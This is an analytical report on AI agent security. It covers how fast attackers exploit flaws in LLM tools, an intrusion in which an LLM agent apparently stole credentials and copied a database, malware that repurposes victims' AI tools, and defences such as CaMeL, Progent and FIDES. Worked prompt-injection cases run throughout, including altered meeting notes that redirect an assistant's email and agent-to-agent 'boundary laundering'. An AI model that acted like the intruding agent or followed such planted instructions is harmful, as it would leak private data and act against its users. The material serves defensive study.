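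These flaws were all easy to exploit. None required a login, and each advisory named the vulnerable part of the program and the missing check. Sysdig believes attackers are using AI to turn such advisories into exploits, and argues in the LMDeploy post that a detailed advisory is effectively a prompt for a code-writing model. This is plausible, but the recorded attacks don't establish it, because a competent programmer could have written any of these exploits in an afternoon. In the Marimo case, Sysdig itself judged that the attacker explored the machine by hand, and at one point the attacker mistyped a standard network command.

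The three cases may also be a poor guide to how quickly attackers usually act. Sysdig's decoys only show when somebody first attacked Sysdig, so the first attack anywhere could have come earlier. However, companies have more reason to publish a post about a 10-hour gap than about a flaw that nobody attacked for months, so published cases may be faster than usual. In VulnCheck's wider data, 28 of the 495 exploited flaws were in AI products. Garrity names security tools, developer tools, device-management platforms and desktop applications as the categories that attackers reached fastest, but does not include AI products.

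Sysdig sells runtime detection, and all three posts recommend it as a response to short patching windows. But the LMDeploy post rates a configuration setting highest for return on effort. With this setting, Amazon's cloud releases credentials only if the request includes a session token, which the attacker could not request through the flaw.

### How long companies stay exposed

*Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's summary of its annual breach report, says that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. This was the first time in 19 years of these reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is similar, at 32% of intrusions, but exploits have topped its list of entry points for six years running.

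Patching takes much longer than the fastest exploitation. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited. According to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*, the median time to resolution was 43 days, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws.

The exposure window is roughly the time to patch minus the time to the first attack. The table shows this window for the median patch time of 43 days and for three days, the shortest deadline that CISA now recommends for high-risk flaws.

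| Software | Advisory to first recorded attack | Exposure if patching takes 43 days | Exposure if patching takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | about 20 hours | 42.2 days | 52 hours |
| LMDeploy (from GitHub's main listing) | 12 h 31 min | 42.5 days | 59 hours |
| Marimo | 9 h 41 min | 42.6 days | 62 hours |

Attacks on Marimo began in half the time of those on Langflow, but for a company that takes 43 days to patch, this adds less than half a day of exposure. Halving the patching time would remove about three weeks. When Mandiant's average was 63 days, a company that patched in 43 would typically have finished before the first attack. That margin no longer exists for flaws like these three, so any further acceleration, from AI or anything else, makes little difference to a company that patches slowly, though it matters more to one that can patch within a day or two.

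The 43-day figure covers exploited flaws in general and may not hold for LLM tools. Sysdig notes that data science teams often run Langflow and may not patch as regularly as the teams that maintain production systems. None of the three flaws was on CISA's list when Sysdig published its findings, so a company that uses the list to decide what to patch first would have started late. Sysdig uses a shorter median patching time of about 20 days, which still leaves a Langflow user exposed for around 19 days. The calculation also assumes that attackers can reach the software from the internet. A firewall or a login page in front of it would have blocked outsiders' requests on the first day.

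### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

There is more direct evidence of an AI agent operating after a break-in. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion in which Sysdig attributes the activity after the attacker got in to an LLM agent. It was the first such intrusion Sysdig had captured.

The attacker entered through the Marimo flaw at 18:23 UTC and about 30 seconds later began collecting credentials, including two sets of keys for cloud services. At 19:26 the attacker used one set to log in to an Amazon Web Services account, where a store of secrets held the private key to a bastion, a server through which staff reach an internal network. The attacker logged in to the bastion at 19:30:30 and opened eight short sessions, searching for files and passwords. One file held a database password. By 19:32:23, 113 seconds after the first login to the bastion, the attacker had used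 that password to copy the contents of an internal database.

Clark says the attack took under an hour, but his own timeline shows about 69 minutes. Nothing visible happened for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the Marimo session and the first use of the cloud keys. Clark does not name a victim or make clear whether the machines were decoys.

His argument that an agent was involved rests on what the attacker typed during the 113 seconds:

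- The attacker dumped tables with names close to those in Langflow's database, plus one called "credential" that no Langflow release contains. Nothing on the gateway identified the application, so Clark thinks a model was guessing from general knowledge.
- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands. Clark considers this a model's planning note, because the commands were arriving too quickly, and from too many addresses, for a person to be typing them.
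- The commands suited a program that would read the results. They put separators between outputs, cut long listings short and discarded error messages.
- Later commands used values that earlier ones had found, including the database password.

The point about table names is weaker than Clark makes it sound, because the attacker had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds before the first dump. If "credential" was on that list, the attacker didn't have to guess the name. The attacker's addresses came from a pool on Cloudflare's network that spreads requests across many locations, so their number is poor evidence against a human operator with a script. Clark accepts that a well-written script can contain any one of the formatting habits, and relies instead on the combination.

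Together, these signs still make an LLM agent the most likely explanation. A script written in advance rarely contains a remark about what to try next, and the choice of commands followed what the attacker had just found. It is unclear how much a person directed the attack. Alger (2026) reported that AI had driven it "entirely", but Clark, in his post, limits the claim to the stages after the break-in.

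The break-in itself does not support the idea that AI has shortened the time to exploit, because Marimo's advisory had been public for 32 days and a fixed version was available. It is also unclear how much time the agent saved afterwards. The attacker who explored a Marimo decoy by hand in April also stole its credentials in under three minutes, though with a much simpler job. Clark describes the change as one of cost rather than capability. Attackers have to write a script for each kind of target, while an agent can work out the steps as it goes and carry on when it finds something unexpected.

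Sysdig has reported two related cases. Brucato's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* describes a November 2025 attack on a cloud account, and Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes another intrusion through Marimo on 29 May 2026. These cases make the May attack look less like a one-off, but they are not independent confirmation because Sysdig made all the attributions.

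Other intruders have become faster without AI. Criminal groups often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another taking over to steal data or deploy ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original infection. Some intruders also became more patient, and the median time before a victim discovered an intrusion rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

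### A hijacked agent is already inside

The attacker on 10 May had to get from a notebook to a cloud account, then to a gateway and then to a database. An agent that a company has connected to its database needs none of these steps. After a successful prompt injection, the harmful tool call may run as soon as the model's next reply arrives.

Mandiant's and VulnCheck's figures count flaws in software, so neither provides good statistics on this kind of speed. The May intrusion gives a rough idea of the pace, with eight sessions in 113 seconds, or about one every 14 seconds. At that rate, the deceived email assistant would need well under a minute to find the budget, look up an address and send the email.

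Attackers have begun to use the AI tools they find on victims' machines. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checks whether the infected computer has command-line AI tools and, if so, gives them a prepared prompt to search for configuration files. The attacker can thus use an agent that the victim installed, along with whatever access that agent has.

Time to exploit has no clear meaning for prompt injection. There is usually no patch date to measure from, since the underlying weakness is the model's inability to separate instructions from data. A vendor can block a particular attack route, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak, but an attacker who finds another can use it without waiting for an advisory.

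### Has AI caused the acceleration?

Two of the largest annual reports give different impressions of how much AI has helped attackers. Verizon states that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws faster, "shrinking the window for defense from months to mere hours". Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. The two claims are compatible if AI saved attackers some time on break-ins that would have happened anyway. But Verizon's more specific claim needs more support, because its announcement gives no method for separating the effect of AI from other causes.

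Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025 on Garrity's half-yearly comparison. That number barely changed even though VulnCheck counted 45% more published flaws than in the previous six months. It should have risen if AI were generally turning advisories into exploits within hours. Exploit-writing may not have been what held attackers back, since they also need worthwhile targets that are reachable from the internet.

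AI's ability to read advisories can't account for exploitation that began before an advisory existed, and such zero-day exploitation pushed Mandiant's average below zero. AI could also contribute by finding unknown flaws, but exploitation records show little sign of this so far. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped to discover, mostly in the work of defenders and researchers. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. He concludes that the effect has been "real but modest". His employer sells exploit intelligence and would, if anything, benefit from a more alarming conclusion.

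Some evidence does suggest that AI has sped up exploitation. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, high-severity flaws rose from 71 cases in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The drop in VulnCheck's median from 120 to 80 days is also consistent with AI helping attackers exploit flaws they would once have left for later. But more disclosures, better detection of attacks and better-organised criminal groups could produce the same numbers, so neither figure is proof that AI is the cause.

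These statistics don't rule out that AI has already made a difference, or that it soon will. Verizon's and Mandiant's reports cover 2025, and VulnCheck's data stops in June 2026. The statistics also record only the first known attack on each flaw. If agents make it easy for many more people to exploit a flaw that one skilled attacker has already used, the number of victims could rise sharply while the average time to exploit stays the same.

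## How can an application be built so that injected text cannot choose its actions?

A developer can give the agent few harmful actions, or fix its sequence of actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written. Limiting the actions is simpler and can help almost any agent, but the developer can't remove actions the agent needs, such as sending email for an email assistant. Fixing the sequence lets an agent keep powerful tools, but it doesn't suit every task, and by itself it doesn't stop injected text from changing the address to which the assistant sends a document.

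### Taking power away from the agent

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege applies to agents with little change. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving an agent less access than its user has where the task allows, and applies the same principle to individual tools. For example, the standard `find` command can run a program on every file it matches, so a search tool without that option is safer for an agent that only needs to locate files. The harness can also have the model name the tools it will need at the start of each task, then disable the others.

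The tools that remain available to an application can still do damage. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that has committed to using only `find` and `mv`, the command that moves files. Injected text could still lead the assistant to search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which code can reach only the files and network addresses that the developer has allowed. An agent that answers questions about a company's database by writing Python should run that Python in a sandbox, so that injected code can't damage the production system or contact an outside server. The agent remains just as useful, but it needs the company's data inside the sandbox, and that data can still leak through its answers and charts. Data can also leak from the email assistant, since any sandbox around it must let emails out.

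The harness can also keep the mail account's password hidden from the model and add it to each request after the model has named the tool. An injection then can't make the model reveal the password. This protection fails if the agent can open a file that contains the password, and Check Point's finding of working credentials in published settings files suggests that such files are not rare. Hiding the password also doesn't limit its use, because the harness will apply it to whatever email the model requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

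### The Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a warning about stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other damage. The rule concerns three properties of an agent:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something, such as by deleting a file, or communicate with the outside.

Within one session, an agent that acts on its own may have at most two of these three. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide some other reliable check.

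Meta describes three ways an email assistant could follow the rule. It could read messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could work in a test environment with no private data. Or it could send emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

In the example of Bob's document, an outsider can edit the meeting notes. The first arrangement would prevent the assistant from reading the notes, which would make the task impossible. A test environment is no use to someone with a real inbox. The third arrangement, like the restricted mail account described earlier, protects the budget but not the salary list, although somebody reviewing the draft might notice the wrong attachment.

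Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risk. That is fair when code removes one of the properties. It is less convincing when all three properties remain and a person approves each action, and Meta itself lists a user blindly confirming a warning as a way for such designs to fail. Meta also accepts that the rule is hard to apply to some useful agents, such as those that run unsupervised in the background.

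An agent can change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then gain access to internal systems only after the harness has permanently switched off the agent's outside communication.

### Separating planning from reading

A useful email assistant needs all three of Meta's properties, but no single model inside it needs all three. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

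Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `VAR2`. The privileged model outputs an instruction to show `VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the summary. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model receives that order, and it can't delete anything.

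The ban on passing text back has one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then safely show it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also still use an injected summary to trick the user, for example into pasting a block of scrambled text into a website to see a funny picture, when the text is really the user's encoded private data.

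### The six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably secure a general-purpose agent built on current language models, so they propose giving up some generality for security. Their principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees, and recommend combining them.

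In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses actions but never receives their results, so text planted in those results can't influence it. For example, a shop's chatbot might turn each customer's message into one of a few fixed actions, such as fetching a link to the last order or opening the password settings. Ordinary code then shows the customer the result.

In plan-then-execute, the model chooses its tool calls before it reads any results, and the results can't change that list. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model commits to one call that reads the calendar and another that emails John. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but it can change what the email says.

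The map-reduce pattern prevents the text of one document from affecting how the agent handles another. Suppose the agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and a second step collects the files marked "yes" and emails them. An attacker can still write a file that is wrongly marked "yes" and sent to accounts, but they could have achieved that with a fake invoice.

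The dual-LLM pattern described above is a more general version of map-reduce. The planning model may not read any untrusted text, as in the email summary example.

In code-then-execute, the planning model writes a complete program in advance instead of a list of calls, and untrusted data cannot change that program. For the schedule, a three-line program might read the calendar, use a quarantined model to tidy up the entries and email the result to John. As with plan-then-execute, an injection could alter the schedule that John receives.

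Context minimisation addresses attacks in the user's own message by removing that message from the prompt before the model writes its reply. For example, a customer asking a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The harness then deletes the request, and the model writes its answer from the query's results alone.

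### Does a weakness survive in eight of ten cases?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications and assess most of the resulting designs for utility and security. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents Against Prompt Injection*, Hirschberg (2026) claims that Beurer-Kellner's team acknowledges a remaining weakness in eight of the ten. Hirschberg, a co-founder of ARMO, which sells runtime monitoring, argues that monitoring has to cover the attacks that the patterns don't prevent.

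Hirschberg arrived at the figure of eight himself. For each application, he took the most constrained design that had a security assessment and looked for a concession. The table compares his count with the original assessments.

| Application | Weakness that Hirschberg counts | Does the original assessment support it? |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Malicious files can end up in the wrong place | Only for the dual-LLM design; a stricter action-selector is "trivially immune" |
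| Database agent | Data can leak through the analysis | Yes |
| Email and calendar assistant | Attackers can influence the content of emails | Yes |
| Customer service chatbot | Attackers can manipulate the matching of requests to a permitted list | Partly; everything on the list is presumably safe to carry out |
| Booking assistant | Calendar entries and hotel descriptions can carry injections | Only for a weaker design; the two strongest have no assessment |
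| Product recommender | A review can make its product fit every category | Yes, though a well-written fake review could do the same |
| Résumé screener | Candidates can raise their own ranking | Yes |
| Medication leaflet chatbot | Users can make it leave out relevant passages | Yes |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | None counted | Yes; a rigid format leaves no room for an injection in the symptom summary |
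| Software engineering agent | None counted | Mostly; an injection is unlikely to survive the formatting, which is short of impossible |

Five of the eight hold up as Hirschberg states them. The file assistant doesn't meet his own criterion because he passed over the most constrained design, though that design also loses most of the benefit of using a language model. He acknowledges the problem with the booking assistant. For the chatbot, he omits the statement that the permitted requests are presumably safe. "Eight of ten" is therefore an oversimplification, but he is right that most of the useful designs leave the attacker some influence.

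His explanation is that the patterns fix which tool the agent calls but leave open the values it passes to the tool, such as an email's recipient. This describes plan-then-execute well but is not true of all six patterns. An action-selector with a fixed list may have no open values, and map-reduce can limit a model's answer to yes or no.

Hirschberg also argues that checking the values wouldn't help, because a check can confirm that an address is well formed but not that it is the right one. He concludes that the defender has to compare each call with the agent's past behaviour. The defender could also check where the address came from, as CaMeL does.

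### How CaMeL protects Bob's address

Google DeepMind researchers published CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL repairs a flaw in his dual-LLM pattern. The researchers illustrated the flaw with a version of the request about Bob's document in which the meeting notes also contain Bob's address.

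CaMeL begins by giving the user's request, and nothing else, to the privileged model, which writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For this request, the program would look roughly like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes("Bob")
doc_name = quarantined_llm("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = quarantined_llm("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
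send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. At the second and third lines, it passes the notes to the quarantined model, which has no tools. The program can require the model's answer for the third line to be formatted as an email address, so a paragraph of instructions would be rejected.

Suppose the outsider has replaced Bob's address in the notes with their own. The quarantined model correctly extracts that address, which has the right form, and the last line of the unchanged program sends the budget to the outsider. Separating the two models works as intended, since the altered notes add no action to the plan. The attack succeeds because the plan already includes sending a document to whatever address the notes contain.

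CaMeL's interpreter prevents this by attaching tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. The notes carry an "untrusted" tag, which `address` inherits because the program derived it from the notes. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter checks the tags against a rule, such as one that allows emails only to trusted recipients. The outsider's address came from untrusted notes and isn't already trusted under the user's policy, so the interpreter stops and asks the user to approve it.

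If nobody has tampered with the notes but Bob has a new address, the interpreter asks the same question. The check only establishes whether an address comes from a source the policy treats as trusted, not whether it is Bob's. A developer could avoid many of these questions by having the program take addresses from the company directory.

Tags can also help with the salary list, where the outsider changes the document's name but not Bob's address. If the salary list's tag allows only the personnel department to read it, a rule that checks the recipient against the tag will block the email. If Bob is a permitted reader, the email goes through, but he was already allowed to see the file.

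### What CaMeL costs and what still leaks

Narisetty and colleagues report from the original paper that CaMeL, tested with OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Companies usually pay for models by the token, so a task that cost 10 cents without the defence would cost nearly 30 cents with it.

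Some of the extra expense may be avoidable, because the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper. It only has to extract facts from text, which is easier than planning. Willison points out that running it on the user's own machine would also keep the user's emails and files from the company that supplies the planning model.

Somebody also has to write and update the rules. The CaMeL researchers list this among the system's limitations, along with users' fatigue at repeated approval requests. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still struggles with the access rules of Amazon's cloud and is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about such policies. Developers also have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's interpreter, whereas Progent, described in the next section, can be added to an existing agent.

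The CaMeL researchers also demonstrated side channels in their own system, through which information escapes without appearing in any tagged value. Narisetty and colleagues identify these as implicit flows, an old problem in information tracking in which a program's decisions reveal the data behind them. For example, a program might email a supplier only if a confidential file mentions a merger. If the email's text contained nothing confidential, a check on that text alone would find no problem, but a supplier who knows how the program works would learn about the merger from the email's arrival.

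Rules for individual tools can be too strict and too lax at once. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rule that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's payment tool. Roughly, the rule allows a payment only if the recipient's details come from the user alone and the recipient is allowed to see all the other details of the payment. This stops the agent from paying a bill that arrived by email, even if the user asks it to, because the account details are in the email. But the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet from a certain shop, the agent looks up the price online, and a web page planted by an attacker can inflate it.

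### Tasks that resist a fixed plan

A fixed plan suits tasks whose steps the model can foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most requests to an email assistant are of this kind. Even "reply with the information the sender wants" has predictable steps: the assistant reads the email, works out the question, searches for the answer and replies.

Programming tasks are harder to plan in advance. Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, give the example of an agent that has to run a program's tests and fix whatever fails. The first failure might come from a simple counting error or from two processes interfering with each other, and each requires different changes. Fixing one failure can reveal another, so the agent can't write a detailed plan until it has seen the results. A fixed plan can also fail on simpler tasks. An agent that plans to get last week's sales figures from a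 billing service may find that the service has retired the web address it uses. It should then look up the new address, but with a strictly fixed plan it can only repeat the failed request.

The plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, but nobody can list every error in advance. Branches also give an attacker some influence, because untrusted data may determine which branch the program takes.

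AgentDojo barely tests this limitation. Xiang and colleagues report that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or rules during the task. An agent that failed all six would lose only about six percentage points, so CaMeL's 77% is weak evidence of how well it would perform at debugging.

Xiang and colleagues propose letting agents revise their plans, with a model judging each revision. To make the judge harder to manipulate, the system would show it a structured description of the proposed change, but not the original web page or error message. The description might state, for example, that the change would replace one billing address with another. They accept that this approach gives up any formal guarantee, and aim instead to make simple attacks fail and serious ones require substantial resources. Their position paper does not test whether such a judge would resist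 a determined attacker.

*Twin Agent* takes a different approach, limiting how much the reading model can pass to the acting model. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, start from an ordinary agent that chooses each action from trusted information *T*, untrusted information *U* and its history *I*. They give the untrusted information to an "Explore Agent", which can't take privileged actions, and let it send a short hint *H* to a "Safe Agent", which can. Ideally, the hint would make the Safe Agent's choice as close as possible to that of the ordinary agent:

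$$\min_H \; \mathcal{D}\big(\pi_s(T,H,I),\ \pi(T,U,I)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Budget}(H)\le b$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi$ are how the Safe Agent and the ordinary agent choose actions, $\mathcal{D}$ measures the difference between them, and *b* is the maximum length of the hint. In practice, the system doesn't solve this equation. It prompts the Explore Agent to supply only what the Safe Agent needs for its next step. When the task is to fix a reported bug, the Explore Agent reads the report, which a stranger may have written, and the Safe Agent edits the code without seeing the report.

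Hu and colleagues report that the design keeps utility high and prevents injections on AgentDojo and on bug-fixing tasks. Its security depends on limiting the length of hints, because they observed that successful attacks on the strongest current models tend to be long. They also add a detector that screens each hint. Neither protection is a guarantee, and a length limit seems a poor defence against false data. An email address is about 20 characters long, so the outsider's false address for Bob would easily fit into a hint.

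### When several CaMeL agents work together

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, with an orchestrator agent instructing the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group.

Researchers built a system with an orchestrator, an agent that could query a database and an agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarising all the job applicants, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

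The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as untrusted data, and neither changed its program. The orchestrator then put the summary, with the planted instruction still in it, into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction as trusted text and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that every such group of two or more agents is open to it as soon as one tool returns untrusted data, if users can ask for any ordinary combination of tool calls.

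The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions. It can't see the data but can refer to it by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data keeps its tags when it passes from one agent to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attack attempts for each model and configuration. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-4.1 had the largest drop, from 36.1% to 0.5% and then to zero, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, and the researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance.

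The loss of utility was much larger than the seven points in CaMeL's original test. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models may therefore reduce the loss, though about 14 points is still a lot for a company to accept.

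Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests with no rules about the values that agents pass to their tools. They were testing whether planted instructions could add actions to a plan, which is what the 0.0% measures. Given the altered notes, an agent in the same configuration would still have sent Bob's document to the outsider, because no rule would have checked where the address came from.

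## How does software check each action before it takes effect?

An application that follows a fixed plan can still send a planned email to an outsider's address. Deterministic enforcement can prevent this by running ordinary code between the model and its tools to check every call. It is hard to ensure that every call passes through this code and that the rules and the data they rely on are correct.

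### Anderson's requirements, applied to agents

Anderson required a reference monitor to run on every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. An agent can fail each requirement in a different way.

A check may not run on every action if the model has to start it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant whose prompt set out a strict procedure for requests for private information. The assistant had to check who was asking, then get consent from the person concerned, before answering. In one scenario, a man's ex-wife who wanted his diagnosis shared a Notion page with a blank section and invited the assistant to add its notes. The model treated this as ordinary teamwork and wrote the man's health details on the page without starting the procedure. This attack and two others extracted 43.8–75.6% of the sensitive items,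 compared with 1.9–3.0% for older attacks on the same procedure.

Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which moves the trigger into code that intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best competing defence. FlowSeal is only partly deterministic, because an isolated language model still judges whether a proposed text reveals a protected record.

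Tampering can be as simple as an agent editing the settings file that lists its own permissions. A check can also fail, less obviously, when it relies on a value that the model supplies. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied agents that change database records while other programs are changing them too. A common safeguard gives each record a version number and refuses the agent's change if the number has changed since the agent read the record. When the researchers took the expected number from the model's output, unsafe changes got through on 4.9% of decisions, even though there was no attacker. Some models had miscopied the number, and the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the software kept its own copy of the number, no unsafe changes got through.

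The check must be small enough for people to verify, including both its code and its rules. Comparing an address with a directory entry takes only a few lines of code. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that a policy written by a language model makes this requirement harder to meet even if the checking program is tiny, as is the case with Progent.

### Progent: rules for each tool

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a program that compares each tool call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the email assistant, in a slightly simplified notation, the list might be:

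```
forbid send_email         when not (to match "@company\.example$")
allow  find_meeting_notes when person == "Bob"
allow  look_up_address    when name == "Bob"
allow  search_files
allow  send_email
```

If the altered notes lead the model to email the budget to the outsider, the first rule blocks the call. Progent then returns an error message explaining the refusal and prompting the model to continue the task another way.

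Even this short list is easy to get wrong. Without the dollar sign, which marks the end of the address, the pattern would also accept an address at company.example.attacker.net. If the mail tool has a field for copies, that field needs its own condition. The salary list still reaches Bob because no rule restricts the attachment.

A company, developer or user writes lasting rules, such as the first one, by hand. A language model writes the others for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The model can also propose changes as the agent gets more information. For example, once the directory returns Bob's address, the model might propose replacing the last rule with one that allows only that address.

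These later proposals are risky because the model may have read planted text by then. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical formulas, to compare the proposed rules *P′* with the current rules *P*. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its rules. With the solver in place, any proposal that would allow a new call takes effect only if whoever handles approvals agrees to it.

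The solver shows that the new rules are no looser than the old ones, but they can still be wrong. If the company had never written the first rule, altered notes could lead the model to restrict `send_email` to the outsider's address. Progent would apply this restriction without asking anyone, because it is narrower than allowing every address.

Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, a test set covering ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. To represent a careless user, the researchers had Progent approve every request for looser rules, so the results reflect how well GPT-4o wrote rules rather than how much protection the solver's guarantee provides. The rules GPT-4o wrote from the user's request alone, without later changes, reduced the AgentDojo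 rate to 2.5%. On Agent Security Bench, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

The attacks in both test sets were fixed in advance, though Progent also held up in a small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues. Even with better rules, Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires, such as a listing that leads a shopping agent to choose one product over another, and it doesn't check text that the agent shows the user. Users can install it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent then bypass it, which violates Anderson's first requirement.

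### FIDES: labels that travel with the data

Progent's rules look at what an address is. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, also takes account of where it came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach a label with two parts to every value the agent handles. One part records whether the value is trusted. The other records its secrecy, either as "public" or "secret" or, more usefully, as a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the label

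$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

Here *i* is the trust level and *R* is the set of permitted readers. A value derived from two others is untrusted if either of them is untrusted, and only people permitted to read both may read it.

FIDES can apply two checks before a tool call. The first requires that the decision to make a consequential call came from trusted information. A company can also require that some or all of the call's arguments came from trusted information. For messages, Costa and colleagues suggest requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted content, since otherwise an assistant could never send a summary of a web page. The second check requires that everyone who will receive the data is permitted to read it.

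In the email example, suppose that the outsider can read the meeting notes as well as edit them, and that the user, Bob and a colleague called Carol may read the budget. The values would then have these labels:

| Value | Source | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The user | Trusted | Anyone |
| Meeting notes | Shared document | Untrusted | User, Bob, outsider |
| Name of the document | A quarantined model's reading of the notes | Untrusted | User, Bob, outsider |
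| Budget, as fetched | File store, using that name | Untrusted | User, Bob |
| Bob's address | Company directory | Trusted | All staff |

Carol drops out of the fourth row because the assistant used the notes to choose the file, and she may not read the notes.

If the planning model read the notes itself, everything it produced afterwards would be untrusted, and the first check would block the email even if nobody had tampered with anything. FIDES avoids this by keeping the notes in a variable, much as in Willison's dual-LLM pattern. The decision to send the email then depends only on the user's request. The address is trusted and Bob is a permitted reader, so the email goes out.

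Like CaMeL, FIDES would treat an address taken from the notes as untrusted and block the call. If the outsider changed the document's name to that of the salary list, which only the user and the head of personnel may read, FIDES would allow only readers permitted to see both the salary list and the notes. Only the user is permitted to see both, so FIDES wouldn't send the file to Bob.

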